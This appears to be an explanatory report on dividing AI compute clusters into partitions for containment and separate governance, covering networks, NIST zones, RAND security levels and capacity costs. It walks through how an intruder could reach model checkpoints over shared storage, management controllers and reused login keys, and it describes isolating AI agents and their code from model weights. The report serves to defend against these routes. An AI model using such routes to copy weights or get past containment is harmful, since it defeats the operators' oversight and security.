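# Partitioning AI Compute Clusters for Security and Separate Governance

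## What an AI cluster is made of and what partitioning divides

An AI compute cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train AI models or run them for users. The bigger ones hold tens of thousands of specialised chips or more and fill whole buildings. Operators usually wire them so that any machine can exchange data with any other, because this is the fastest arrangement and keeps expensive chips busy. Partitioning means dividing a cluster into parts that cannot freely reach one another. Operators do this to keep a break-in or fault within the part where it began, and to let different authorities, such as a company's security team, a customer or a government inspector, oversee different parts.

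The model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are usually the part of such a cluster that most needs protecting, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

### From chip to building

The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI far faster than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, though Google and Amazon design their own. Very fast memory in the same package as the chip holds all or part of a model's weights while the chip works. A server combines several accelerators with an ordinary processor, an operating system and network cards, and a rack is a cabinet of servers.

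Inside a server or rack, the scale-up network joins the accelerators. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects eight GPUs on a single circuit board in the A100 and H100 generations, and 72 GPUs in one rack of the later GB200, according to the supercomputer engineer Lockwood. The links are short pieces of copper, so the chips have to sit close together, and power and cooling limit how many fit. A second layer of switches would connect more GPUs but would take power that the GPUs could have used. The scale-up network therefore physically ends at the board or the rack, which makes that a convenient place to draw a boundary.

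The scale-out network connects the racks, using InfiniBand (a type of network from supercomputing) or specialised Ethernet. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the network's purpose as making tens of thousands of accelerators function as one system.

Storage systems hold the training data and the models. Much of the raw data sits in object stores, which cheaply hold very large collections of files of any format, while faster file systems serve the data in current use. A training job reads from storage in large batches and regularly writes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model's weights. Checkpoints let a job resume after a crash, but they are also complete enough to be worth stealing.

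Users reach the cluster over a separate, more ordinary network. A gateway routes each request to a server that can answer it. Data transfer nodes move large files in and out of the cluster.

Nearly every server has a small second computer on its motherboard, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which runs even when the server's own operating system is off. Operators use it to switch machines on and off, change how they start up and install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe these controllers as connected over their own management network and independent of the server's operating system, so wiping and reinstalling a server does not necessarily remove an intruder from them. The control plane, the software layer above all this, controls who may use which machines and how the networks are configured.

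The building supplies power and cooling to everything in it. A cluster can also extend beyond one building. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which joins several sites with dedicated optical fibre to train one model across them. An attacker can try to tap these long-distance links.

### Direct memory access between machines

On an ordinary network, a program that wants to send data hands it to the operating system, which splits it into packets and passes them to the network card. The receiving machine's operating system takes in the packets, applies its firewall rules, works out which program the data is for and copies the data to it. These steps take processor time, but they also let the operating system refuse or log the transfer.

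Remote direct memory access (RDMA) takes the operating system out of that path after setup. A program first registers a region of memory with the operating system, which fixes the region in place and gives the network card its location. The card issues a key for the region, and the program sends the address and key to its partner on another machine. The partner's card can then send requests to read or write at that address, with the key attached. The receiving card checks the key and the address range and moves the data straight to or from memory, which can be the accelerator's own memory. The processor takes no part in the transfer, and the operating system has no record of it.

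An RDMA request fails without a valid key, so a machine's memory is not all open to everyone. But RDMA traffic bypasses any firewall in the operating system, and security software that monitors the operating system cannot log it. Any control over RDMA therefore has to sit in the network cards and switches, as InfiniBand's partition keys do. Ordinary hardening of every server can leave the fastest path between them no more secure than before.

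Clusters use RDMA anyway because training would be far slower without it. Guo and Tomlinson attribute its adoption to the massive data exchanges that training requires, and they note that a variant, RDMA over Converged Ethernet, runs on Ethernet equipment.

### NIST's four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones according to what the machines do. They adapted the scheme from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, and the reason for it still applies. Guo (2024) explained in a presentation of the supercomputer version that the zones provide different services and face different threats, so different security guidance may suit each.

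The computing zone holds the accelerators and handles training and inference (running a finished model). The data storage zone holds datasets and models. The access zone handles connections between the cluster and the outside. It authenticates users and administrators and contains the gateway and the data transfer nodes. The management zone configures and monitors the other zones, and Guo and Tomlinson give it more logging and compliance work than the management zone of a supercomputer.

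The scheme sorts machines rather than cables. Laid over the networks of a typical cluster, it gives roughly this picture:

| Network | What it carries | Zones it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Exchanges between accelerators in one server or rack | Computing only |
| Scale-out | Exchanges between racks, mostly by RDMA | Computing, and storage where the file servers share it |
| Storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished weights | Computing, storage, and access through the data transfer nodes |
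| User-facing | Requests, answers, logins, file transfers | Access, and from there computing and storage |
| Management | Power control, firmware, configuration, monitoring | All four |

Only the management network is designed to reach every part of the cluster, so the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating it as "Tier-0", security engineers' label for systems whose compromise would compromise everything else. The zones are also less neatly separated in practice than on a diagram. For example, a gateway can sit inside the computing zone when AI agents running there need to call other models.

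Zones group machines by function, so a cluster with four well-separated zones may still let every customer's job reach every other customer's job inside the computing zone. A partition normally cuts across the zones. It includes some of the accelerators, some of the storage, a way for users to connect and a way for someone to manage it, and it depends on shared components for anything it doesn't have to itself.

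The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related effort. Several of these subjects were on the agenda of NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* workshop in July 2026. Anyone who judges a partition by the four zones alone will therefore miss, for example, a cooling loop shared by two halves of a cluster.

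NIST published the draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson took comments until 25 September. No revised version had appeared by early October. The draft is voluntary and its recommendations are general, but it may still affect contracts. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out that earlier NIST publications of this kind ended up in federal procurement rules. NIST plans to build on its supercomputer guidance, which it completed in May and which includes 60 security controls adapted to such systems (NIST, 2026).

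### Partitions, and two ways to make them

A partition is a part of a cluster whose machines can reach the rest of the cluster only through defined and controlled paths, or not at all. Operators can enforce this separation in two ways.

Physical separation uses distinct equipment, cabling or buildings, so no shared device has to enforce the division. If two groups of servers plug into separate switches with no cable between them, someone would have to install a cable to connect the groups, because changing the switches' settings could not do it.

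Logical separation uses configuration or cryptography on equipment that the partitions share. Both groups of servers plug into one switch, and a rule on the switch drops any packet that would pass between them. This is cheaper, and an operator can move a server from one group to the other in minutes. However, the groups stay separate only while the rule is correct, the switch's firmware has no exploitable flaw, and nobody hostile can log in to change the rule.

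Physical separation has to be assessed for each network in a cluster, so describing a whole cluster as "physically separated" means little. For example, the accelerators in two partitions may have separate switches while both partitions keep their files on the same storage system, where only access permissions keep the files apart.

Suppose a company owns four servers with eight accelerators each. Servers 1 and 2 train a new model, and servers 3 and 4 run an older model for customers. All four connect to one scale-out switch, one storage system, one management switch and one user-facing network. The company worries that customers might find a way into the training servers, so it sets a rule on the scale-out switch that blocks all packets between the two pairs of servers.

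An intruder now takes full control of server 3 through a bug in the software that answers customers. The scale-out network is closed to him, but three other routes remain:

- **Storage.** Server 3 mounts the same file system as the training servers. Some file servers, including those that use the common NFS protocol in its basic mode, accept whatever user identity the client machine reports. The intruder controls the client machine, so he reports the identity of a training engineer and copies the latest checkpoint.
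- **Management.** Full control of a server often gives access to that server's own BMC, which shares a switch with the BMCs of servers 1 and 2. Known weaknesses in these controllers, according to Guo and Tomlinson, include leaked credentials and insecure remote interfaces, and an attacker can move from a controller into the server it manages.
- **The user-facing network.** Administrators log in to all four servers over it. If one of them left a reusable login key on server 3, the key may open servers 1 and 2.

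The company closed only one of four paths, so the intruder can still get the weights without using the scale-out network. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and separate storage, management and logins but leave the scale-out switch open. The two groups can then still exchange data by RDMA, in transfers that are not visible to their operating systems.

The scale-up network plays no part in this example because it ends at the edge of each server. If the boundary ran through the middle of a 72-GPU rack, the scale-up network would be another path to close, and Nvidia provides NVLink partitions for that purpose.

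### Why training needs the network and inference mostly does not

Where a cluster can be divided and still be useful depends on which machines need to communicate with each other, and this differs sharply between training and inference.

A large training job runs many copies of the same model at once. Each copy processes different examples and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model. The copies have to remain identical, so they combine their gradients before changing any weights (an operation called all-reduce), and then all make the same change. This happens at every training step, many thousands of times. A gradient contains one number per weight, so at two bytes per number, each copy of a model with 100 billion weights has about 200 gigabytes to combine with the others at each step. The accelerators may sit idle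 until the exchange finishes.

During inference the weights do not change, so copies of the model do not need to synchronize them. Each copy handles its own users' requests, and the text of a question and its answer is usually a few kilobytes. Much more data moves within each copy. The chips reread the weights from their own memory to produce each fragment of text, and when a model is too big for one chip, the chips that share it also exchange intermediate results, ideally over the scale-up network.

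A boundary between two copies of a model that serve users therefore barely slows them, while a boundary through the middle of a training job can stall it. A low enough cap on traffic between groups of accelerators could therefore serve as a control, since it would hamper joint training and barely affect inference. The difference is smaller when operators spread one serving copy over several servers, which raises inference traffic between machines, or use training methods that synchronise less often. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, combines training and inference, since many copies generate text and periodically receive new weights.

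The constant exchange of data in training also spreads errors. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. If that result enters a gradient, all-reduce spreads the error to every copy of the model. A partition inside the job could not prevent this, because the job depends on that exchange.

### Containment and separate governance

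Containment, the older and more familiar of the two purposes, limits what an intruder or a fault can reach from a given starting point. Faults alone would justify some attention to it. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in very large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that the failure of one server can set off a cascade that halts a training run lasting several weeks.

Separate governance concerns who may decide what happens in a part of the cluster, including who approves jobs, reads the logs and can order a shutdown. It is needed because the parties in a shared cluster want different things, which Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from theft and sabotage, and the operator has to protect the facility against both groups' code.

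A division can achieve one of these without the other. Suppose the company in the example buys a second switch, storage system and management network, so that servers 1 and 2 share none of this equipment with servers 3 and 4. An intruder on server 3 now can't get to servers 1 and 2. But the same manager still approves every job on both sides, and the extra equipment doesn't stop him from training a model that he promised a regulator not to train.

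Now suppose the company keeps the original shared equipment but gives an outside inspector authority over the training servers. Jobs there require her approval, and she receives the logs. The company still governs the customer side. Even if both govern their parts well, the intruder on server 3 can still copy the checkpoint from the shared storage. The company's administrators also run the control plane for both sides, so they can start a job without her approval and remove it from the logs she receives.

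## Choosing what to separate and how strongly

Builders can divide a cluster more reliably by starting with what it holds, then working out who should be able to reach each item and who should decide about it, than by following its cabling. They have few finished designs to copy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, AI laboratories and data-centre operators currently either treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

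### From a list of assets to a set of boundaries

The decision takes four steps:

1. List the assets. In most AI clusters these are model weights (including checkpoints), training data, research code, customer data and management credentials, meaning the passwords and keys with which administrators control the machines.
2. For each asset, list who must not read it and who must not change it.
3. For each asset, list who has authority over it, which includes approving its use, reading the logs and ordering a shutdown.
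4. Keep assets together where the answers match, and draw a boundary where they change.

Operators need to decide separately who can read data and who can change it. Much training data comes from the public internet, so its owner may not care who reads it, but an attacker who can change it can plant errors in the model. Operators also need to restrict software as well as people. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using tools, as insiders alongside employees and contractors.

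Research code is harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. This knowledge is not confined to one file, and a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The paper's main principle is compartmentalisation, which means keeping complete insights in few places and showing them only to people who need them. A boundary around research code therefore has to separate groups of staff as well as machines.

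When two assets differ only slightly, it is usually better to keep them in one partition under the stricter rules. Taken literally, step 4 could put every asset in its own partition, which would be expensive because each partition needs its own spare capacity and staff.

What to separate, and how strongly, can vary within a single machine. For example, a customer's question and the model's weights have different owners, but both must be in the same accelerator's memory for the model to answer.

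### Users, model owners and operators

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" that arises when, for example, a hospital sends patient records to a model that a software company owns and runs on rented machines. The hospital is the user, the software company is the model owner, and the owner of the machines is the operator.

The hospital worries that the software company, the operator or another customer will read the records. The software company worries that the operator's staff will steal its model's weights, or that a customer will send enough queries to train an imitation on the answers (a distillation attack). The operator runs code from both and worries that some of it will break out of its virtual machine, the software boundary around a tenant's programs, and take over the server.

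Separating tenants from one another solves only part of the problem. Guo and Tomlinson point out that several tenants may share one accelerator, and that a tenant may find remnants of the previous tenant's data in memory that wasn't properly cleared. Giving each tenant its own machines removes that risk, but the operator's administrators still control every tenant's machines.

Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant's data from the operator as well. The processor handles the data inside a protected area that neither administrators nor the operating system can read, and the data stays encrypted everywhere else. The research organisation RAND (2024) warned that the versions then available for GPUs did not protect against physical attacks, which matters because the operator has physical access to the machines.

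Confidential computing also prevents the operator from inspecting a tenant's code for attacks on the facility, because the operator can't read the tenant's memory. One compromise is to combine confidential computing with dedicated machines, so that hostile code can reach little beyond its own tenant's servers.

Guo and Tomlinson treat security as a responsibility that all three parties share. Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that their discussion of measures puts more weight on the operator's obligations. That emphasis makes sense for separating tenants from one another, which only the operator can do, but it is a poor response to distrust of the operator because the operator would be in charge of the protection.

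### The ladder of separation

Designers also need to decide how strong each boundary should be. The usual options can be roughly ranked by strength, and the stronger ones generally give an attacker more to defeat.

| Rung | What an attacker must defeat | What the partitions share and must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler rules | Rules on where jobs start, and file permissions | The scheduler, the operating systems and every network |
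| Network configuration | Filtering rules on switches and network cards, or the login of someone who can change them | The firmware of that equipment and the software that configures it |
| Encryption with separate keys | The protection around the keys, or a machine that has already decrypted the data | The key management system, and any processor that both partitions use |
| Dedicated machines | The network between the machines, or their management controllers | Switches, storage and the management network |
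| Dedicated networks | The few devices that connect the partitions, or an administrator with access to both | Those devices, the staff and the building |
| Air gap | The people and storage media that go in and out, or the equipment's suppliers | The staff, the suppliers, and power and cooling |

A scheduler assigns jobs to servers. It can confine a team's jobs to certain servers, but it controls only where a job starts. Once running, a job can connect to any server the network lets it reach, so scheduler rules are better at preventing accidents than attacks. Network configuration can block connections to servers outside the team's set.

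Encryption protects data that an intruder has already reached. In the earlier four-server example, if the training servers alone had held the key to the checkpoint, the intruder would have copied a file he couldn't read. But many storage systems encrypt their own disks and decrypt files for any request that looks legitimate, and such a system would have given him a readable copy. Encryption also doesn't stop an intruder from deleting files or taking weights from the memory of a machine that is using them.

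Dedicated machines keep partitions from sharing processors and memory. A server that moves between partitions is not really dedicated, since one partition's tenant could leave malicious firmware on it for the next. Dedicated networks go further by giving each partition its own switches, storage and management network. The partitions then connect at only a few points, which the builder can keep simple and watch closely.

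An air gap removes even those, but attackers have crossed air gaps. RAND lists crossing an air gap among 38 ways to attack model weights, and finds that attackers have used the vast majority of them.

Stronger forms of separation do not make the weaker ones unnecessary. Two partitions on dedicated machines still have an easy path between them if they share a storage system and an encryption key. How strongly partitions are separated from each other is also a poor guide to their protection from the operator, who can physically reach the machines on both sides of an air gap. The most useful measure against the operator is encryption with keys that the operator does not hold.

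### RAND's five security levels

The right security level depends on who is likely to attack. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks on model weights into five categories by the attackers' resources. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection needed against one category. RAND normally introduces a measure against an attack method at the lowest level where the experts estimated that attackers have more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with that method. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

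| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main separation measures | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access control for sensitive assets, basic encryption | Scheduler rules and file permissions |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, strong encryption, keys in a key management system | Network configuration and separate keys |
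| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Weights in a few central places, on devices with no less-secure uses and no other organisation's work | Dedicated machines |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate setups, hardware limits on outgoing data, simple special-purpose hardware at every connection | Dedicated networks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, from which at most 50 gigabytes may leave each month | Air gap, except for copies that serve users |

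The match with the ladder is approximate. At SL2, for example, RAND mentions virtual networks (one switch acting as several) only as a way to keep guests off the work network. At SL5, copies of the model that serve users can't be fully isolated, so RAND proposes keeping them inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but can't output its weights, though it knew of no such device.

Separation is only one part of each level. SL3 also includes background checks and an insider-threat programme, and requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 eight. A laboratory that puts its weights in an air-gapped room but does not vet its staff falls far short of SL5, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

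The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Builders can therefore treat the lower levels as a fairly firm guide and the upper ones as closer to informed opinion.

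RAND lets the owner decide which level a model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do the same in their version of the scheme for research know-how, which introduces formal compartments and network segmentation at the third of five levels.

### The Thomson clusters

Small developers also divide their computing. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how the information company Thomson Reuters developed models for legal, tax and news work by further training open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Its technical team had at most three dozen people and used no more than 368 GPUs. The team uses a primary cluster, a sandbox cluster for running code written by models, and a GPU cluster.

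The sandbox is easy to justify by the procedure above. A model that writes code during training can produce far more programs than people could review, and some will be faulty or harmful. The sandbox should isolate this code from every other asset. This need not slow training much, because the programs and results that cross the boundary usually amount to far less data than the accelerators exchange in a training step.

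The primary cluster and the GPU cluster may be separated as much for hardware reasons as for security, since work that needs no accelerators is cheaper to run on ordinary servers. But the accelerators have to hold the model weights during training, so this boundary is also worth guarding.

The original weights were public, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. The retrained weights are worth much more because they are the result of the whole development effort. Chen and colleagues put that effort at about $40 million, though the final training run cost under $450,000. SL3 looks like a reasonable level of protection for such a company, because it covers theft by criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

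The number of clusters in a design is a poor guide to how strongly they are separated. If one administrator's login can reconfigure every cluster in a three-cluster design, the separation is no stronger than network configuration would provide, even if each cluster has its own machines.

### A hypothetical laboratory

Suppose a laboratory owns 512 servers with eight accelerators each, or 4,096 accelerators, in one building. It is training a new model whose weights take up one terabyte, and it sells access to an older model. AI agents do part of its research by writing and running experiments. An independent evaluator tests each new model before release. The laboratory wants SL4 for the unreleased model and SL3 for the older one.

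The two models need separate entries in the list of assets, because a model is only as safe as its least protected copy. When the laboratory eventually copies the new model to the customer servers, it will have to accept SL3 for that model or strengthen those servers, even though the training copy has stronger protection.

An agent's model also needs to be separated from the code the agent writes, because only the model needs access to the weights. The laboratory therefore runs the model on the customer inference servers and the code in a sandbox, with some accelerators for small experiments. The agents reach their model through a gateway, as customers do. An attacker who hijacks an agent can then run programs only where there are no weights to steal, although he may still get the research code for the agent's current task.

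The evaluator wants to hide its test questions from the laboratory, which could train the model to pass them, and the laboratory wants to keep the evaluator from copying the weights. The questions and the weights still have to be on the same machine. The laboratory sets aside servers with a copy of the new model, and the evaluator can send questions to these servers but cannot log in. The questions stay encrypted under the evaluator's key until they are inside a protected area of the processor. The servers hold a copy of the unreleased model, so they need the same protection as the training servers.

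| Partition | Main assets | Who must be kept from them | Who has authority | Separation from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Unreleased weights, training data, training code | Customers, agents, the evaluator, most staff | Head of training, with the security team's consent for any copy of the weights | Dedicated machines and networks, with capped outgoing traffic (SL4) |
| Customer inference | Weights of the model on sale, customer data | Outsiders, most staff, and each customer from the others' data | Product team, and customers over their own data | Dedicated machines and networks, with network rules and separate keys between customers (SL3) |
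| Agent sandbox | Agents' code and results, the research code they need | Outsiders, customers, the evaluator | Research team, though the security team can stop any job | Dedicated machines and networks, a gateway to inference, no internet access |
| Evaluation | Copy of the unreleased weights, test questions | The evaluator from the weights, the laboratory from the questions | The laboratory over the weights, the evaluator over the tests | As for training, plus encryption under the evaluator's key |
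| Management, one network per partition | Management credentials | Everyone except named administrators | Security team | A dedicated network and separate credentials for each partition |

None of these partitions has an air gap. Customers have to reach the inference servers over the internet. The training servers could run without outside connections, but the laboratory is not aiming for SL5, and an air gap would make it slower to move new data in and finished weights out.

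### Whether isolation slows research too much

A strict boundary can leave the weights less safe than a looser one if researchers evade it, and many researchers will object that boundaries like these slow their work so much that people will find ways around them. RAND notes that much existing software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) needs full access to the weights, which its SL3 rules forbid. Even at SL2, it expects that researchers may make untracked copies of the weights on other servers so that they can use them, and it lists extra, less secure copies as an attack route.

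It is unclear how often workarounds happen. RAND relied on interviews and published cases rather than counts, and its experts disagreed about the burden of restricting access. Some insisted that only a few tens of people should have access to the weights, while others thought so strict a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that protecting research know-how from the most capable states could mean restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

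RAND proposes giving researchers several permitted ways to work. At SL3, up to 100 people may run any code on the weights, provided that they can take out only a small amount of data. Up to 50 may work without an output limit on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. For the first group, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month, which is enough for many logs and charts. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model.

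RAND also suggests limiting quotas to about 50 accounts, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year. But its example of a limit on total output is less than one percent of the weights' size per year, or under 10 gigabytes for the same model. A builder who wants the stricter limit would have to give researchers much smaller quotas.

In the hypothetical laboratory, the slowdown would mainly affect people who study the unreleased model's internals. Experiments on small models can run outside the training partition under looser rules, as long as they do not expose valuable research code. Before closing a route to the weights, the laboratory should find out what staff use it for and give them another way to do that work. It should then keep searching its networks for stray copies of the weights, delete any it finds, and ask the researchers responsible what they could not do through the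 permitted routes.

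## Sizing the partitions

Partitioning a cluster makes it less convenient to use and reduces its usable computing capacity. Each partition needs its own spare machines, idle machines in one partition cannot run jobs waiting in another, and a synchronous training job cannot be larger than the partition it runs on. How much capacity is lost depends mostly on how small the partitions are and whether their boundaries line up with the hardware's own divisions.

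### Spare servers

Suppose a cluster has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, or 10,000 accelerators in total. Assume each server is out of service 1 percent of the time, servers fail independently, and a spare can immediately replace any failed server in its own partition. The operator wants to have enough spares 99.9 percent of the time, which allows a shortage for about nine hours a year.

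On average 12.5 servers are down at once, but the operator has to plan for bad days. The binomial distribution gives the chance that at most s of n servers are down:

P(at most s down) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to s

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i servers from n. With all 1,250 servers in one pool, 24 spares are enough 99.89 percent of the time and 25 are enough 99.95 percent of the time, so the operator needs 25. In a partition of 250 servers, 8 spares are enough 99.89 percent of the time and 9 are enough 99.97 percent of the time. Five such partitions need 45 spares, or 40 if the operator accepts falling just short of the target. The total rises because spares left unused in one partition can't replace failed servers in another.

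Those 45 spares meet the target for each partition separately. Each partition needs 10 spares, or 50 in total, for all five to have enough simultaneously 99.9 percent of the time.

| Division of 1,250 servers | Spares if servers are down 1% of the time | Spares if servers are down 3.83% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 25 (2.0% of the cluster) | 70 (5.6%) |
| 5 partitions of 250 | 45 (3.6%) | 100 (8.0%) |
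| 25 partitions of 50 | 100 (8.0%) | 175 (14.0%) |

Splitting the cluster into a few large partitions therefore takes away little usable capacity. Going from one pool to five reduces it by 20 servers, or 1.6 percent of the cluster. Very small partitions lose a larger share of their servers. If the hypothetical laboratory's evaluation partition had eight servers, two of them would have to be spares.

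The 1 percent figure combines how often servers fail with how long they stay out of service. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 63-server training cluster in South Korea, counted 17 failures in 55 days, or about 0.5 percent of servers per day. If each failure lasts two days, servers at that rate are out of service 1 percent of the time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of those faults needed repair by the vendor. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), maintenance that targeted recurring faults cut the daily failure rate of a cluster used by a small language model's developers from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

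The higher rate in the table comes from *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports faults over 160 days on a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs. On average, 3.83 percent of the servers were faulty, and the 99th percentile was 7.22 percent. If servers had failed independently with the same average, the 99th percentile would have been about 6.4 percent. Failures therefore bunched together somewhat more than the formula assumes, which can happen when servers share power or cooling.

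Servers also differ in reliability. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. A partition with such servers needs more spares than the table shows, and replacing the bad servers may help more than adding spares. Lablup kept three servers in reserve, which would be enough 99.6 percent of the time under the 1 percent assumption.

These calculations matter most for training, where one missing server can stop the whole job. A partition that serves users loses one copy of the model when a server fails, and the remaining copies continue with slightly longer queues.

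### Idle machines behind a boundary

Suppose every job in the same cluster needs 25 servers. One pool can run 50 jobs at once, and each of five partitions can run 10. Jobs arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly around an average of 10 hours, and there is enough work to keep 80 percent of the servers busy.

The standard formula for such queues, Erlang C, shows that 9 percent of jobs wait in the single pool, and the average wait over all jobs is about 5 minutes. In the divided cluster, 41 percent wait, and the average is about 2 hours. To bring the average back to 5 minutes, the operator would have to keep the partitions only 51 percent busy. The example assumes that work is spread evenly across the partitions. If one partition is busier than the others, its queue grows while machines elsewhere stand idle.

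Records from a working cluster show how much capacity quotas can leave idle. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied six months of records from an Alibaba system with 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 internal departments. Each department had a quota, and many kept spare capacity to cover peaks and failures. When Alibaba let low-priority jobs borrow this idle capacity, the share of GPUs allocated to jobs rose from 68 to 93 percent. The departments belonged to one company, so this shows what pooling can recover among users who largely trust one another.

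A job can hold GPUs without using them. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed 40 million job records from the same Alibaba system and found that 52.7 percent never became ready to run, although their machines had enough GPUs. Most of the records came from batch inference, and about 92 percent of training records did become ready. An operator who sizes an inference partition from past allocations could make it much too large.

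Sharing can save even more when many models each have few users. Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba needed only 213 GPUs, down from 1,192, to serve dozens of models when it let several models take turns on one GPU. A boundary around each model's hardware would prevent that saving.

GPUs can also sit idle inside a partition while jobs wait. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) simulated this by replaying records of past jobs. Most of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 completely empty servers, but the usual scheduling methods left only 20 to 30 empty. There were more idle GPUs in total than the next job required, but they were scattered across partly used servers. About 10 to 20 percent of GPU capacity went unused throughout the 90-minute window.

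A scheduler can reduce the number of partly used servers by filling those first. In *Kant*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with their employer ZTE's scheduler on a cluster of 8,000 GPUs, and the share of partly used servers fell from 8.5 percent to below 1 percent. The share was higher in their smaller inference clusters, where each server is a larger fraction of the total. Dividing a cluster makes the problem worse, since every partition has its own partly used servers.

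### The largest training job

If 9 of a partition's 250 servers are spares, 241 are left for jobs, or 1,928 accelerators. One job could have used 9,800 accelerators on the undivided cluster. Zeng and colleagues note that large jobs, those on 256 or more GPUs, are few but use over half of all GPU time in big clusters.

Memory rarely prevents a large model from training in the smaller partition. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the weights and associated training data structures of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at up to 10.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 135 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Training also needs memory for intermediate results, but 1,928 accelerators leave plenty of room. The main drawback is slower training, since the job has about a fifth of the accelerators.

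Training a model on a fifth of a cluster usually takes less than five times as long as on the whole cluster, because large jobs waste more of their capacity on communication. In simulations by Shou and colleagues of a 405-billion-parameter model on ordinary eight-GPU servers, an eightfold increase from 1,024 to 8,192 GPUs made training only about 5.4 times as fast. Smaller jobs also suffer fewer interruptions. According to *SPARe* (2026), for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. If each network link lasts five years on average, as Patel and Nishball assumed, link failures alone would interrupt a job on 9,800 accelerators about every 4.5 hours and one on 1,928 about every 23 hours.

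A partition's size limits the size of a training job only if the boundary blocks gradient exchange or makes it too slow. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design in which the network between groups of GPUs was seven times slower than the network within them, but one job could still use several groups. An operator who wants to run occasional cluster-wide jobs could open a similar path between partitions, but the partitions would not be separate while the job ran.

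### Boundaries through a rack

A boundary between racks cuts only relatively slow links, while one through a rack-scale group of accelerators also cuts the scale-up network that the most demanding exchanges depend on. In Lablup's cluster, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with others in its server over NVLink, counting both directions, and about 0.1 terabytes per second with other servers over InfiniBand.

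Training software uses the scale-up network for tensor parallelism, in which a group of accelerators shares the arithmetic of every layer of the model. The groups have fixed sizes, often 8, 16 or 32, and any accelerators left over stay idle. A 72-GPU rack holds exactly nine groups of eight. If it is split into halves of 36, each half holds four groups and has four GPUs left over, so 11 percent of the rack is idle even with no failures. Splitting it into 32 and 40 avoids that loss, but neither partition can then hold a group of 64.

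Failures add to the waste. Shou and colleagues give the example of two 32-GPU units that run groups of 16, with one failed GPU in each. Each unit has 31 working GPUs, enough for one group, so 30 are left over in total. If the same GPUs form a single 64-GPU unit, 62 are working, three groups fit and 14 are left over.

Smaller units also make large jobs slower. In the same simulations, a job on 8,192 GPUs used 42 percent of the chips' peak computing power with groups of 32 and 35 percent with groups of eight. Shou and colleagues were proposing a rival to Nvidia's rack design and ran the comparison on their own simulator, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

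The two sides of a divided rack are also likely to share switches and maintenance. A failed NVLink switch can slow both partitions, and a technician may have to stop both to replace it. Dividing a rack can also leave one side without a spare server. *ACOS* (2026), for example, proposes racks with eight working servers and one spare, so that a job can restart in the same layout after a failure.

One drawback of larger racks is that a single GPU failure reduces the whole rack's ability to run tensor parallelism, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025). If a fault takes a full 72-GPU rack out of a job, another whole rack has to replace it, so small partitions built from such racks need proportionally more spare capacity than the table shows.

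### Fixed and adjustable partitions

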